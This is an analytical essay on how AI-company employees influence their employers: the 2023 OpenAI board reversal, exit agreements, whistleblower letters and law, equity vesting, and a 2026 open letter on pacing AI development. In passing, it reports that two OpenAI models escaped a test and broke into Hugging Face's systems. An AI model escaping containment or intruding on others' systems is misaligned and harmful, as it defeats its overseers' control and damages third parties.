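On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered all of them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. On 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

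The OpenAI case is the clearest example of AI staff overruling the people who formally control a company. They used that power to restore a chief executive, not to question whether OpenAI should build its next model. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been preparing a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. By overruling the board, they showed that powerful employees can weaken a check on a company as well as provide one. Two of the departing directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later argued that AI companies can't reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit.

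### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that employees leaving OpenAI had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to lose about $1.7 million, or 85 percent of his family's wealth.

Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Within a week of the report, the company released most former employees from their promises. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

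On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of the 13 stayed anonymous. They asked companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- a culture that allows open criticism
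- no retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that debate was important. Most of the signatories had already left, so they had little to threaten it with. Their letter and Kokotajlo's refusal worked by embarrassing the company and attracting legislators' attention. The following year, California passed a law covering part of the second and fourth demands.

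### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

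More than 1,100 people signed the open letter at first, and Notebookcheck counted 1,293 names two days later. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes an estimate that divides each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn. By this rough measure, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Senior people were more likely to sign, and the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

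Not everyone who signed wanted AI to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Leo Gao of OpenAI, by contrast, called the race "deadly" and wanted companies to coordinate on slowing down.

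John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, valued the letter because it created common knowledge. Researchers who had kept their doubts to themselves could now see that hundreds of colleagues had signed it. Abdalla and colleagues found that computing students greatly underestimate one another's ethical concerns. A public list of names could therefore encourage others to speak, even if the government ignores the letter.

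Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. Supporting it was easy for them because the signatories asked nothing of their employers and didn't threaten to leave.

In September Amodei called for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Two days later President Trump said that "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Fox News that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can stop. But the signatories had written that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone.

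On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside audits and a board committee to oversee the process. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord contains no legal penalties. Outside audits could help with pacing, because companies need a way to check that their rivals have slowed down, but the accord doesn't limit how fast any company develops AI.

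There were still no new laws by early December, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). But Anthropic had postponed some releases and delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks. That is the most concrete slowdown since the letter, though it is unclear whether staff pressure contributed. In his September essay, Amodei gave two other reasons for slowing down: AI was advancing much faster, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face.

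Some staff now want much more than the letter requested. More than two dozen people spoke to Axios for a November report on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the summary in *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026), many employees no longer believed their companies could release the most powerful models safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Several thought executives had lost touch with the danger. These people spoke anonymously, whereas most signatories of the milder letter used their names.

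| Protest | Signatories | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | Cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | Google let the contract lapse and kept its weapons pledge until 2025 |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | More than 700 | Reinstate Altman and resign | Altman returned within days |
| Right to warn, 2024 | 13 | Protect people who warn of risks | Partial protection under a 2025 California law |
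| DeepMind, 2024 | About 200 | End military contracts | No meaningful response by August 2024 |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | 1,293 by 30 July | Government support for tools to pace AI | A voluntary accord and no new law by early December |

The group that was largest relative to its company, and had the most believable threat to leave, got the fastest result. Five cases can't establish a rule, especially when the demands differed so much, but they fit Hirschman's account better than the idea that scarce researchers get whatever they ask for.

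### What it costs to leave

A researcher's threat to resign is less believable when resigning would cost her money. AI companies pay much of a researcher's income in shares that "vest", or become hers, over several years. If she leaves early, she forfeits any that have not yet vested.

Suppose a company grants a new researcher shares worth $4 million. The shares vest in equal monthly amounts over four years, but she gets none until she has worked there for a year, a delay known as a cliff.

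| She resigns after | Keeps | Forfeits | Forfeits if the share price has tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | $0 | $4 million | $12 million |
| 12 months | $1 million | $3 million | $9 million |
| 30 months | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| 48 months | $4 million | $0 | $0 |

The forfeited amount overstates her loss, because she would have had to work for those shares. If she resigns after 30 months and a rival offers her $1 million a year in its own shares, she will earn $1.5 million there over the next 18 months. If her current employer's share price has not changed, she loses nothing by moving. If it has tripled, she loses $3 million by joining the rival and $4.5 million by joining a non-profit that pays no shares. Vesting therefore makes it much cheaper to leave for a competitor, which may be doing the same work, than to leave the industry.

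Scarce researchers can bargain for better terms. OpenAI removed its vesting cliff for new employees in December 2025, so they can leave in their first year without losing all their equity. A stock-market listing also helps, because staff can eventually sell their vested shares and live on the proceeds. Staff at a private company may depend on it to arrange a sale. OpenAI's old documents let it exclude former employees from such sales, which gave them another reason not to criticise it.

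A leading researcher on an H-1B visa who loses their job can probably find a new sponsor in time, but a junior colleague may not. The people freest to object are therefore senior, rich and legally secure, and they also have the most influence over what the company builds. Their objections may differ from those a new graduate would raise.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier developers' employees who report dangers, if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk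 as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

SB 53 doesn't protect an engineer who trains models but has no safety duties. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but much of what worries AI researchers isn't against the law. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone who takes a concern to a journalist. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower protection has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers across the US.

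These laws protect people who have information about a danger or an offence. A researcher who doubts that anyone should build a more capable model may have no such information to disclose, because her reasons may be in published papers that her managers have also read. None of the laws gives an employee a general right to refuse work that she thinks nobody should do.

### Does a reputation for safety attract researchers?

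Researchers can also influence companies before they join. If enough of them prefer a careful employer, companies have to become more careful or pay more to hire them.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it after a few recruits have done so. He does not name any practice that spread this way or give figures. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice to fit in, which would mislead the rival companies about how much it matters.

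Anthropic makes a similar claim in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where it could face legal liability for misleading investors. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic presents commitment to its mission as a competitive advantage that helps it attract talented staff. It also warns that drifting from the mission under competitive pressure could damage its culture. These statements are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders think their reputation matters for hiring, but they don't show how many people would have joined or stayed without that reputation.

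In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), the economists Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List measured the effect in ordinary work by setting up a real company and advertising jobs. When they described the work as socially beneficial, 25 percent more people applied, about the same effect as raising pay by 36 percent. Most applicants couldn't have checked whether the description was true. AI researchers know more about their possible employers, but they too have to decide before they can see how a company behaves in private.

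Jacob Coxon, who publicly resigned from Anthropic, had joined because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. He considered the safety work there sincere but hard to protect from competition. A reputation for safety can therefore attract people without keeping them, and those who leave disappointed can damage it.

Candidates have better evidence about a company when it makes a real sacrifice. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic delayed its Mythos model and won't sell to companies based in China, but has also abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't show that the risks are under control. A candidate who looked only at the first two examples would get too favorable a view of the company.

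Independent evaluators could make it harder for companies to fake good conduct. Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like its own staff's. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei promised the evaluators could publish unfavourable findings without editorial control. If rivals did the same, a researcher with several offers could compare the companies' conduct as well as their promises.

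Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) creates a class of shares that will also give employees a formal vote on certain limited matters. A separate trust, meant to keep the company to its public mission, chooses most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule this trust. As at OpenAI in 2023, staff could use their votes to remove a restraint on the company, and their shares give them a financial reason to do so.

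Competition for recruits mostly rewards companies for having better answers about how to build AI. Amodei thinks pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. People who already think nobody should build more powerful models are unlikely to apply to any frontier company, so no company has to change its plans to recruit them. Employees who come to think so after joining have more power, but only while their employer still needs them.
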